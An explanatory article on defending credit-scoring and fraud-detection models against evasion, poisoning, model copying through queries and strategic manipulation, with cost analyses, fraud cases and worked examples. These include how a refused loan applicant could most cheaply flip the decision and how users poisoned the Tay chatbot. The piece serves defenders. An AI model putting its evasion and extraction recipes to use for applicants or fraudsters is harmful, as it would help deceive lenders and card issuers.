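# Hardening Business Prediction Models Against Manipulation

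## What predictive models do in business and how people manipulate them

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate an unknown outcome. Lenders use these models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, card issuers to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and online shops to judge whether a review is genuine. People often know or suspect that a model is scoring them, and some change their data to get the result they want. In *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, the computer scientist David Skillicorn identifies a class of applications defined by this conflict of interest between a model's builders and some of the people it describes. He includes customer relations and individual pricing in this class, along with the more obvious cases of fraud and crime.

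### From past cases to a decision

A company builds a model from a table of past cases whose outcomes it knows. Each row is a case, such as a loan granted three years ago. One column records the outcome, here whether the borrower repaid, and each of the others holds a feature, an input to the model such as stated income. A training program searches for the rule that best reproduces the recorded outcomes, and the company applies that rule to new cases. The result is a score, usually a probability. To turn scores into decisions, the company needs a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. It can choose the cut-off after seeing how the scores of real cases are distributed, which Skillicorn counts as an advantage of models that rank cases over models that sort them directly into two classes.

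Take an invented lender whose model has only three features:

log-odds of default = −0.60 − 0.40 × stated income (in £10,000) − 0.25 × average balance (in £1,000) + 0.90 × missed payments

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Zero means an even chance, and a negative number means less than even. Each feature in the formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount on this scale. The lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default, which equals log-odds of −1.39.

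One applicant states an income of £30,000, keeps an average balance of £1,000 and has missed one payment. The log-odds of default are −0.60 − 1.20 − 0.25 + 0.90 = −1.15, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.15), or 24%, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is 0.24 log-odds away from approval. Changing any one of the three numbers could close that gap, though some changes would be much harder to make than others.

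### Why so many of these models are trees

The lender's formula is a logistic regression, a type of model that regulators and much of the industry still use as their reference, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes gradient-boosted trees as the de facto standard where accuracy matters most. A decision tree sends a record through a series of yes-or-no splits (income below £25,000? any missed payment?) to an end point that holds a number. Gradient boosting grows many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. XGBoost is a common version. The model's score moves in steps, so a small change in income may have no effect, or may cross a split and shift the score at once.

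*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets, then altered the data to find out why the trees did better. Smoothing the outcomes in the training data made the trees markedly less accurate but barely affected the networks, which suggests that trees do better because they fit irregular patterns, such as a risk that jumps at a threshold. Columns with no useful information, which are common in business tables, also hurt the networks more. Boosted trees are also convenient to use. They train and predict quickly without specialised chips, need little tuning and are easier to interpret than neural networks of similar accuracy, as *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) notes.

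Tabular foundation models now slightly outperform boosted trees on credit data. These models are trained in advance on many tables and predict on a new one from examples, without retraining. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, averaged an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best boosted-tree model, CatBoost. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.) But TabPFN-3 understated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, so a lender with a cut-off fixed at 20% would have to correct its scores first. Across 142 datasets, *Beyond IID* (2026) found that foundation models were competitive or better up to about 100,000 rows, while trees and conventional neural networks still did better on larger tables and on tasks where the new cases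 come from groups absent from the training data. A card issuer with millions of payments therefore still has good reason to use trees, which *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common production choice for detecting fraud.

### Evasion, poisoning and strategic manipulation

Evasion means changing the data of a case, without changing the trained model, so that the model makes a wrong prediction. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud model that classifies a fraudulent payment as legitimate once the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

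Poisoning happens earlier, when someone changes the data a model learns from so that the model itself is wrong. For example, a seller might post fake reviews that a shop's staff mistake for real ones, and the next version of the shop's review filter is then trained on them as examples of honest reviews. Skillicorn points out that unusual records are especially useful for poisoning because analysts tend to select them for future training.

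In strategic manipulation, ordinary people change their behaviour or their answers because they know, or guess, what will improve their score. In Skillicorn's example, customers gain by appearing more valuable to a business than they are, because the business treats its valuable customers better. An applicant to the invented lender might borrow from a relative for a few months to raise their average balance. Mathematically, this looks just like evasion, since the model is fixed and the input is altered, but different people do it. The company wants to shut out a thief with a stolen card, whereas the applicant is a prospective customer who may be breaking no rule and may be one of thousands with the same idea.

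Much real evasion is crude. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by mathematical optimisation. The count doesn't measure how often evasion succeeds, because pages that fooled the detector outright never reached the analysts. But it does suggest that attackers can make a detector uncertain without using mathematics.

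Data also change without manipulation. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of incoming data or in the relation between features and outcome. The lender's incoming data might change after it opens in a richer city, and the relation might change if a rise in interest rates makes the same applicants default more often. Manipulation can cause the same changes, but it needs a different remedy because it is a response to the model. Retraining on recent data may be enough after a rise in interest rates, but people who manipulate their scores will study the retrained model too.

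They can also be harder to detect. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 online transactions and tried to detect it without knowing which transactions were fraudulent. His monitoring caught the drift in every test where the distribution of the features shifted, but missed it when only the features' relation to fraud changed. A careful evader causes this second kind of drift by making fraud look like ordinary shopping, and the company then has to wait for customers to report the charges.

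### What the attacker knows

Whether any of this endangers a company depends on the attacker. A threat model is a written statement of what that attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. For the lender, it might describe an applicant who wants approval, has a rough idea that income counts, can misstate that income but cannot change the record of missed payments, and will not spend more than the loan is worth.

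Researchers classify attackers most strictly by how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be probabilities or bare decisions. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case.

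An attacker who doesn't know how a model works can find out by copying it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can take few queries. A logistic regression with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and every query that returns a probability gives one linear equation in them. The lender's formula has four unknowns, so four suitably different applications would reveal it completely if the lender disclosed exact probabilities. Equation-solving does not work on decision trees, but the paper presents a search method that works on single trees. The method copied a tree built from German credit data on the commercial service BigML in about ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. Returning only decisions, without probabilities, raised the number of queries up to a hundredfold but did not prevent the copying.

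An attacker with a good copy of the model can test altered records offline as often as necessary and submit only the one that works. An attack prepared on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack. NIST mentions researchers who got past a commercial email filter this way, by training their own model to imitate it.

Explanations given to customers may make models easier to copy, though how much is in dispute. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of £36,000. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that such explanations let an attacker perfectly reconstruct tree models, including boosted ones. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method needs the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker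 chooses, which deployed services rarely provide. It presents an attack that uses no explanations. On tables of continuous features, the resulting copies agreed with the original model on 7 percentage points more cases than copies from an earlier attack that used explanations. The new attack assumes that the attacker sees probabilities, has some similar data and knows the type of model. The study did not measure whether the copies helped attackers evade the original model.

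All these experiments let the attacker query the model freely. A lender that answers only yes or no, to one identified applicant at a time, reveals far less than a cloud service does, and a thousand applications from one source would attract attention.

### From images to tables

Research on evasion began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that senders could get messages past the simple linear filters of the time, and by 2008 other researchers had poisoned a spam filter by tampering with its training data. The field grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and Biggio, each with colleagues, independently found that an attacker with full access to a model can calculate which small changes to an input will mislead it most. Image classifiers became the standard test case because invisible changes to a photograph could make a model misclassify it. Researchers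 turned to business tables later. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who credit Ballet and colleagues with first drawing attention to these tables, systematically reviewed the literature and found 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on models of tables.

The definition of an attack that comes from work on images does not fit tables well. In this definition, an attacker takes an input *x* with true class *y* and looks for a change δ such that the model no longer assigns *x* + δ to class *y*. The size of the change must stay within a limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest total change that a test attack may make. The budget makes sense for a photograph because people see the same picture if ε is small, so the right answer cannot have changed and the model must be wrong.

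Each column in a table has a meaning, so a small numerical change can represent a large real one. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", which alters only one column. A lender that then refuses the loan has made no mistake, because the applicant really is a higher risk. Columns also depend on one another. In the Lending Club loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, the instalment must match the loan amount, rate and term, and an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A rule that every valid record obeys is called a domain constraint, and software can reject a record that breaks one before the model scores it. The person being scored can also change only some of the columns. Loan applicants enter their own income on the form, for example, but cannot edit a credit bureau's file.

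*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, left roughly 800 records in every category of one column when used on tabular data. This pattern was quite unlike the original data, a sign that many of the attack's records were invalid. A version that followed the logic of the table avoided the problem and took little extra time.

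The hardest assumption to drop is that a change must be too small to notice. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) adapt it in *TabAttackBench*. Since anyone can read the values in a table, they argue, a tester should also consider how many columns an attack alters and how far the new record strays from typical ones. That helps when someone can compare the record before and after the change, but the lender sees only the final version. If the refused applicant writes £36,000 in place of £30,000, nobody will notice the increase unless they ask for a payslip. A size limit borrowed from work on images would rule that change out. Zeng and colleagues, for example, let each numerical column move by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. If incomes had a standard deviation of £15,000, the largest change allowed would be £1,500. On its own, the same limit would permit a slight change to the bureau's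 file, which no applicant can make.

A more useful limit would allow only changes that the attacker can make, afford and get past the company's checks. Standard tests do not yet reflect this limit. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of loans between private individuals, acknowledges that its attacks are stylised and do not fully account for the incentives and verification procedures that shape real borrower fraud.

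## Deciding whether a model needs hardening

Hardening a model costs money and usually makes it less accurate, so a company first needs to know whether attacks would cost it more than hardening would. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that for most companies they would not. Training a robust model, meaning one that an attacker cannot easily fool, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to be less accurate, because they ignore weak patterns that help with honest data but that attackers can exploit. Changes to the process around the model, such as limits on who can query it, often reduce the risk for less money. Boosted trees train quickly, so a lender that uses them will probably worry more about lost accuracy than computing costs.

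### The break-even rule

Raff and colleagues compare what errors cost per case with each model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by hardening, and p the share of cases that are attacks. An error on an honest case costs cₙ and an error on an attack costs cₐ. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model misjudges attacks only as often as it misjudges honest cases. The expected costs are then:

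ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting one line from the other shows what hardening gains and loses. It saves cₐp(A − z) on attacks and adds cₙ(1 − p)z in errors on honest cases, so it pays when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

If both kinds of error cost the same, the costs cancel, as does the pz term on each side, leaving z < A × p. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, so hardening may lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. Counting errors in 10,000 cases confirms this. The ordinary model gets all 100 attacks and 5% of the 9,900 honest cases wrong, which makes 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

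Equal costs are unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A lender can often recover part of a bad loan from an honest borrower, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not help. With unequal costs, collecting the terms in z gives

z < cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit in the example rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points, and a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would break even. The paper's simplified equation omits a z from one term, so it gives wrong answers when the two costs differ. The paper also states that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but under its own rule the tolerable loss grows with A.

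The savings from hardening also have to cover the cost of building the robust model. If every error costs c, hardening saves c(Ap − z) per case. Suppose the robust model in the example loses half a percentage point of accuracy and each error costs £50. Hardening then saves £0.225 per case, so a £100,000 project pays for itself after about 444,000 cases. A small lender may replace the model long before it handles that many.

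### When hardening stops only some attacks

The assumptions about attacks favour hardening. In the text of the paper, the robust model stops every attack. In the equation it lets through a share of 1 − A + z, about 6% in the example, which is still optimistic. A tester can replace both assumptions with measurements. If a share s of attacks fools the ordinary model and a share r fools the robust one, hardening pays when

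z < cₐp(s − r) / (cₙ(1 − p))

The table shows the largest tolerable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when 1% of cases are attacks.

| Attacks that succeed | Equal costs | Attack costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All against the ordinary model, about 6% (equal costs) or 14% (tenfold) against the robust one, as in the paper's equation | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| All against the ordinary model, half against the robust one | 0.51 | 5.1 |
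| A third against the ordinary model, a sixth against the robust one | 0.17 | 1.7 |

The last row is closer to an outsider's attack. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge of it.

Card issuers can use official statistics to estimate the most that hardening could save. About 0.015% of card payments in the European Economic Area were fraudulent in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. These frauds got past the existing checks, so p × s can be roughly 0.015% at most, and many of them will not have involved manipulating a model. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the average loss per defrauded card in the UK as £158 in 2025. At 1.5 frauds per 10,000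 payments and £150 per fraud, a perfect defence would save at most £225 per 10,000 payments. If each wrongly blocked payment costs the issuer £5 (an invented figure), 45 extra mistakes in 10,000 payments would cancel that saving.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a model that approved every payment would be right 99.985% of the time. It also gives equal weight to refusing a legitimate customer and approving a fraudster, although these errors have different costs. An issuer would do better to count the two kinds of error separately and estimate the cost of each.

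A lender has no such public figure for p and has to estimate it, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample of past applications. If 3,000 checks find no manipulation, the lender can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, provided that the checks would have detected any manipulation in the sample.

### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues apply their cost model to three types of attack and three levels of knowledge. The attacks are evasion, poisoning and inversion. Inversion means extracting information about the model or its training data, and they include copying a model in this category.

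| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and copying | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success and may justify a robust model. An unrealistic one is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent. Existing techniques can largely prevent a solvable attack without a robust model, for example by adding calibrated noise to answers so that they reveal little about any one person. An impractical attack needs so much information that it isn't worth the attacker's effort. Raff and colleagues assigned these labels by judgement, with an average company in mind.

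One argument against worrying about white-box attacks is that anyone with that much access has easier options. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to mislead a diagnostic model could instead change the diagnosis in the patient's record. In November 2025 a Seattle court sentenced the organiser of a scheme to steal more than $345,000 from a credit union with an insider's help (SSA OIG, *Leader of Bank Fraud Ring, Who Conspired with Insider to Drain Accounts*, 2025). Using an insider is a more direct route to the money than fooling a model.

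An attacker can come close to white-box knowledge without breaking in, by copying the model through queries as Tramèr and colleagues did. A fraudster only needs a copy good enough to try out altered records. Raff and colleagues doubt that copying is worthwhile because the copy will never be better than the original, but that would matter to a competitor who wants to sell the same service, not to a fraudster.

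The labels for poisoning also understate the risk for some businesses. They fit an attacker who has to tamper with data the company has already collected. A shop that retrains its review filter on new reviews takes its training data from the people it is trying to catch. The paper's opening example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned continuously from Twitter users, who got it to post racist messages.

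A near-zero p doesn't necessarily make the risk, p × cₐ, near zero, because cₐ may be large. If one case in 10,000 is an attack that costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, attacks cost as much as making an ordinary error in every case. Yet in five of the nine cells, Raff and colleagues infer a near-zero risk from a near-zero p, even where they rate cₐ as large.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, advising them to treat robustness as a primary concern because the possible rewards continuously attract attackers. They give the same advice to governments and to companies whose models many customers build on. They write that even an average company should include robustness in its long-term plans, since attackers will turn to the model once other ways in become harder. The paper's title is therefore a poor summary of its advice to lenders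 and card issuers, who should assess each model and harden those most at risk.

### How real attackers work

Much of the disagreement about how common attacks are concerns gradients, the calculations that show which small changes to an input move a model's output most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no real incidents that stemmed from gradients or from the kind of calculated input that researchers study. The altered phishing pages that NIST describes come from the same project, and the tricks used on them had been known for decades.

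Their main explanation is that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. A company's model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that need many queries, and the final decision is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

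Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning and only three gave any price in dollars. In the slides for their conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A database of known incidents cannot settle the question, because a successful evasion may look like an ordinary bad loan. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search.

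People can fool a boosted-tree model built on business tables by trial and error, even though its score moves in steps and has no useful gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the one that works best. An applicant who applies to several lenders with different stated incomes does the same thing more slowly.

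Raff and colleagues also looked at eight real cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They concluded that robust models were most useful after a theft of data or when customers could take the software apart. But they left out attacks that people carried out without using machine learning, which Apruzzese and colleagues found to be common. The most costly remaining case was a fraud on a Chinese government tax office, in which thieves animated stolen photographs to get past a face-recognition check and issued false invoices for $77 million. The fraud involved identity theft as well as fooling a model, and the remedy Raff and colleagues prefer is to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key.

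### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Court records and official statistics show a lot of fraud that involves models in some way. Only fraud in which someone changed a model's inputs matters for the break-even rule, because hardening can do little when a customer hands a password to a thief.

**Lending.** In November 2025 a Houston court sentenced the leader of a loan fraud ring to 121 months in prison. The ring recruited people with poor credit scores and inflated their credit histories by falsely reporting identity theft, according to the IRS's *Ringleader sentenced in multimillion-dollar fraud operation which saddled victims with crushing debt* (2025). This manipulated a model's inputs, because credit scores are calculated from those histories. The case also shows that applicants can sometimes change a credit bureau's file indirectly, presumably because the bureau removes debts that it believes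 a thief ran up. If the applicant to the invented lender got the one missed payment removed this way, the estimated chance of default would fall from 24% to 11% and the lender would approve the loan.

The ring also submitted forged pay stubs. So did a man who made 18 fraudulent loan applications in about six weeks of 2021 and obtained $329,002, according to the IRS's *Dedham man sentenced to 10 months in prison*. He misstated his income, which would be evasion if a model scored the applications, but the IRS doesn't say whether a model or a loan officer approved them. The forged documents deceived whoever was supposed to verify the income. Once a false figure had passed that check, a robust model would have handled it no better than an ordinary one.

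Most recorded payment fraud involves deceiving a person or using stolen details. According to the EBA and ECB, tricking the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe in 2024. In the UK, card fraud rose by 11% to 3.78 million cases in 2025, while losses stayed at about £595 million. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, points to criminals who talk victims into revealing one-time passcodes.

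The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be shifting to smaller sums to escape the banks' defences. UK Finance credits passcodes and other authentication measures with bringing down the average loss, and we can't tell from the totals alone who is right. There is better evidence that scammers game fixed rules. Which? reports that they obtain several merchant accounts and switch between them to stay below the thresholds that would get them banned.

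Deceiving a person can also mislead a model. According to UK Finance, investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which makes the larger payments that follow harder to detect. The victim doesn't intend to fool the bank's model, but the small payments still change the payment history.

An ordinary model with better data may be the best answer to some manipulation. The payments company Stripe replaced its older models for catching card testing, in which criminals make charges to find out which stolen cards still work. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Stripe executive said the company's detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. The break-even rule would miss the option of using better data because it compares an ordinary model only with a hardened version of the same model.

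The largest sums come from Medicare Advantage, a US health insurance programme that pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each patient. The amount is higher for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, so adding a diagnosis raises the payment. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after patients' visits, sometimes more than a year later. The government alleged that Kaiser searched old records for diagnoses to add and tied bonuses to the results, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

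Two more settlements followed that year. Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over inaccurate diagnosis codes for morbid obesity and other conditions, as Reuters' *Aetna pays $117.7M to settle DOJ claims it defrauded Medicare* (2026) reports. The Villages Health, a group of doctors' practices in Florida, agreed to pay $541.5 million after reporting its own false codes to the government, according to HHS OIG's *The Villages Health System LLC Agrees to $541.5M Settlement* (2026).

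These are the clearest examples of manipulated inputs, and none involved the kind of computation that researchers test. They also don't fit the usual definition of an attack well. The formula is meant to pay more for sicker patients, so a model trained to ignore an added diagnosis would underpay for patients who really have the disease. Only someone who compares the diagnosis code with the medical record can tell a false diagnosis from a real one.

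The cases show that manipulation happens and can be very expensive, but they cannot be used to estimate p, because prosecutors pursue large and provable schemes and nobody publishes the number of honest applications or records alongside them. Companies' own impressions do not provide an estimate either. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found no organisational characteristic that predicted exposure to threats. Organisations built more defences if they had been exposed or expected to become a target.

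### What AI agents change

An attack is worth making when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. For a scoring model, that cost includes the skilled work of finding a change that moves the score in the attacker's favor, along with the accounts, identities and documents needed to submit it. AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks reduce the cost of the skilled work most. People who knew the field well won the phishing competition, and an agent can now give some of that knowledge to a criminal who lacks it. It can also run the trial-and-error search on a copied model at any hour.

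Agents make the search easier, but they do less to remove other obstacles. For example, an agent still has to send each test application to the lender under some identity. Agents are therefore likely to raise p soonest where queries are free and anonymous.

This argument is based on costs, and there is little evidence about scoring models in particular. None of the official accounts of the cases above describes an AI agent searching for weaknesses in a scoring model. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say agentic AI is likely to be the next "force multiplier" for criminals, but this is a forecast by companies that sell fraud-detection products. They also describe criminals using deepfakes when opening accounts, but that concerns identity checks, which a lender normally carries out separately from scoring.

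A company can still allow for an increase in attacks by repeating the calculation with a higher p, the share of cases that are attacks. In the original example with equal costs, raising p from 1% to 3% increases the tolerable loss of accuracy from 0.95 to 2.85 points. A hardened model that loses two points would therefore become worthwhile only after the increase. A lender in that position has reason to test the model now and to repeat the audit of applications often enough to notice p rising.

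## Listing what an attacker can change and what it costs

Before generating test attacks, a tester must determine which attacks are possible. The threat model should cover every column in the table, because one column that an attacker can change cheaply may be enough to reverse the model's decision.

### An inventory of columns

For each column, the tester records who supplies the value, whether anyone verifies it, how far it can move, what the move costs and which other columns must move with it. The invented lender's inventory might look like this:

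| Feature | Supplier | Verified? | Possible movement | Cost | What moves with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicant, on the form | No | Up to a plausible salary for the job | Almost nothing | Any ratio that uses income |
| Average balance over 90 days | Applicant's bank | Yes | Up, by as much as the applicant can borrow | Interest | Recorded debts, if the loan reaches the credit bureau |
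| Missed payments | Credit bureau | Yes | None | – | – |

The people who built the model may not know everything an attacker can change. In a post for the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida advises asking software and data engineers which sources feed each feature when the model runs, and whether users control them. A column called "income" might hold the figure the applicant entered on a form or one the lender calculated from salary payments, which is much harder to fake.

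Almeida also recommends finding out which way each feature moves the score, since attackers will only change a feature in the direction that helps them. The signs in the lender's formula show this directly. Boosted trees have no such signs, so the tester has to plot the average score against each feature's values. In Almeida's example, a model's estimate of heart disease risk starts to climb at about age 54. If an insurer paid benefits to people at high risk and relied on their stated age, some customers would learn to claim they were older than 54.

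The inventory also depends on who is attacking. A lone applicant cannot erase a missed payment, but a loan fraud ring sentenced in Houston improved credit histories by falsely reporting identity theft. A lender worried about both needs a second inventory for the ring that includes the price of erasing a missed payment.

### Features that an attacker controls only in part

Most models use features calculated from the raw fields. The Lending Club table that Zeng and colleagues use grows from 63 raw columns to 188 because one-hot encoding turns each categorical field, such as the purpose of the loan, into several columns. The column for the purpose that applies holds a 1 and the others hold 0. Zeng and colleagues first decide which raw fields the attacker controls, then apply that decision to every column made from them. If applicants choose the purpose, they can change all the purpose columns,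 but only together.

Averages are harder to classify because they include past balances, which the applicant can no longer change. Extra money *D* held for *d* of the last 90 days raises the lender's 90-day average by *D* × *d*/90. An applicant who starts ten days before applying would need to deposit £8,505 to raise the average by £945.

One raw field can also feed several features. Suppose a card issuer's model uses the amount of a payment and its ratio to the card's average payment over 30 days. If the cardholder has made 20 payments averaging £40, a thief's £400 purchase is ten times the average. If the thief first made five £100 purchases, the average would rise to £52 and the ratio would fall to 7.7, but the issuer would have five more chances to notice the theft. A test that lowered the ratio directly would miss this added risk of detection. A more realistic test alters the raw records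 and recalculates every feature from them.

### Domain constraints and the mutability mask

The simplest domain constraints set a range for one column. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) limits each of 47 loan features to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data. Other constraints keep categories valid, so that a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Inequalities link columns. For example, the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address. Formulas determine one column from the others. At 1% interest a month, a £10,000 loan costs £332 a month over 36 months but £222 over 60, so an applicant who asks for a longer term also changes the instalment.

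Some rules compare the altered record with the original. In Simonetto and colleagues' network traffic data, for example, an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

A mutability mask marks each feature the attacker can change with a 1 and each fixed feature with a 0. The test attack multiplies every proposed change by the feature's entry, so a 0 cancels the change. The lender's mask for a lone applicant is (1, 1, 0). The mask is necessary even when the constraints are complete, because a record with no missed payments is valid but this applicant cannot produce it.

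### Writing constraints by hand or mining them

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their constraints by hand, in a small language that combines features and constants with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". The loan data needed ten rules linking columns, seven of them non-linear, and the network data needed 360. Writing constraints this way takes a lot of work and requires someone who knows the rules.

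*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automatically mines constraints from the training data, alters a record until it fools the model, then uses a logic solver to repair the record if it breaks any constraints. These are denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, no two loans can have the same amount, rate and term but different instalments. The mining program tolerates a violation rate of up to 1%, because otherwise one mistyped record could eliminate a true constraint. CaFA then ranks the constraints, favouring short ones with a lot of support in the data, and keeps the best.

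To choose how many rules to keep, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness and soundness on data from a bank's marketing campaigns. Completeness is the share of genuine records that satisfy every rule, and soundness is the share of corrupted records that break at least one. They made the corrupted records by violating four rules known to be true. One of these is that a client the bank had never contacted before has no result from an earlier campaign.

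| Rule set | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from an older mining method | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The 3.5 million constraints come from comparing each of 7,000 rules with 500 training records. They catch every corrupted record but also reject most genuine ones.

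If the rules omit a true constraint, the tester counts impossible records as successful attacks, and the model looks weaker than it is. A false constraint makes the model look safer than it is, because the test excludes records that an attacker could submit. Simonetto and colleagues' ranges may exclude such records, since an applicant can earn more than anyone in the training data.

On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% with a rule set of roughly the same quality as the 100-rule set to about 30% with one close in quality to the 5,000-rule set. The true rate could be higher or lower than 30%, because the 5,000 rules miss a quarter of the corrupted records and reject 12% of the genuine ones.

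Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to carry out the attacks on 11 real phishing pages by editing each page to match the altered record, and got about 55% of the pages past their detector. The mined rules did not help, because they left out subtle dependencies between the proportions of different types of link. An attack that ignored the rules and changed as few features as possible did just as well.

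Mining is particularly poor at finding arithmetic rules. To save time, CaFA compares each column only with the same column in another record, so it cannot express the instalment formula. The rule about two identical loans is a partial substitute, but it does not constrain an applicant who asks for an amount that no earlier borrower requested. Testers should therefore write known formulas by hand and use mining to look for rules that nobody wrote down. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CaFA but uses two other attacks, partly because they come with constraints curated by hand.

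### The cheapest way past the lender

The inventory lets a defender price an attack. The refused applicant has to lower the log-odds of default by about 0.236. Each extra £10,000 of stated income lowers the log-odds by 0.40, so overstating income by about £5,900 is enough. Each extra £1,000 of average balance lowers them by 0.25, so raising the average balance by £945 is also enough. Borrowing £945 for 90 days at 20% a year costs 945 × 0.20 × 90/365, or about £47. Borrowing £8,505 for only the last ten days raises the average by the same amount and costs the same in interest, but the applicant may not find a lender for that much.

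While the lender takes income on trust, the false figure costs almost nothing. Checking payslips changes the cheapest route:

| Check on income | Cheapest route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overstate income by £5,900 | Almost nothing |
| One applicant in ten, who loses £500 if caught | Raise average balance by £945 | £47 |
| Every applicant, ignoring differences of up to 5% | Overstate income by £1,500 and raise average balance by £705 | £35 |
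| Every applicant, allowing no difference | Raise average balance by £945 | £47 |

The £500 is an invented value for the trouble of being caught. A one-in-ten chance of losing it makes the lie cost £50 on average, slightly more than borrowing. The last two rows assume that a convincing forged payslip costs more than £47. Under these assumptions, no check on income can raise the cost of evasion above £47, because the applicant can always borrow to raise the balance instead. The lender would have to look into recent deposits to raise the cost further.

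### Budgets in money

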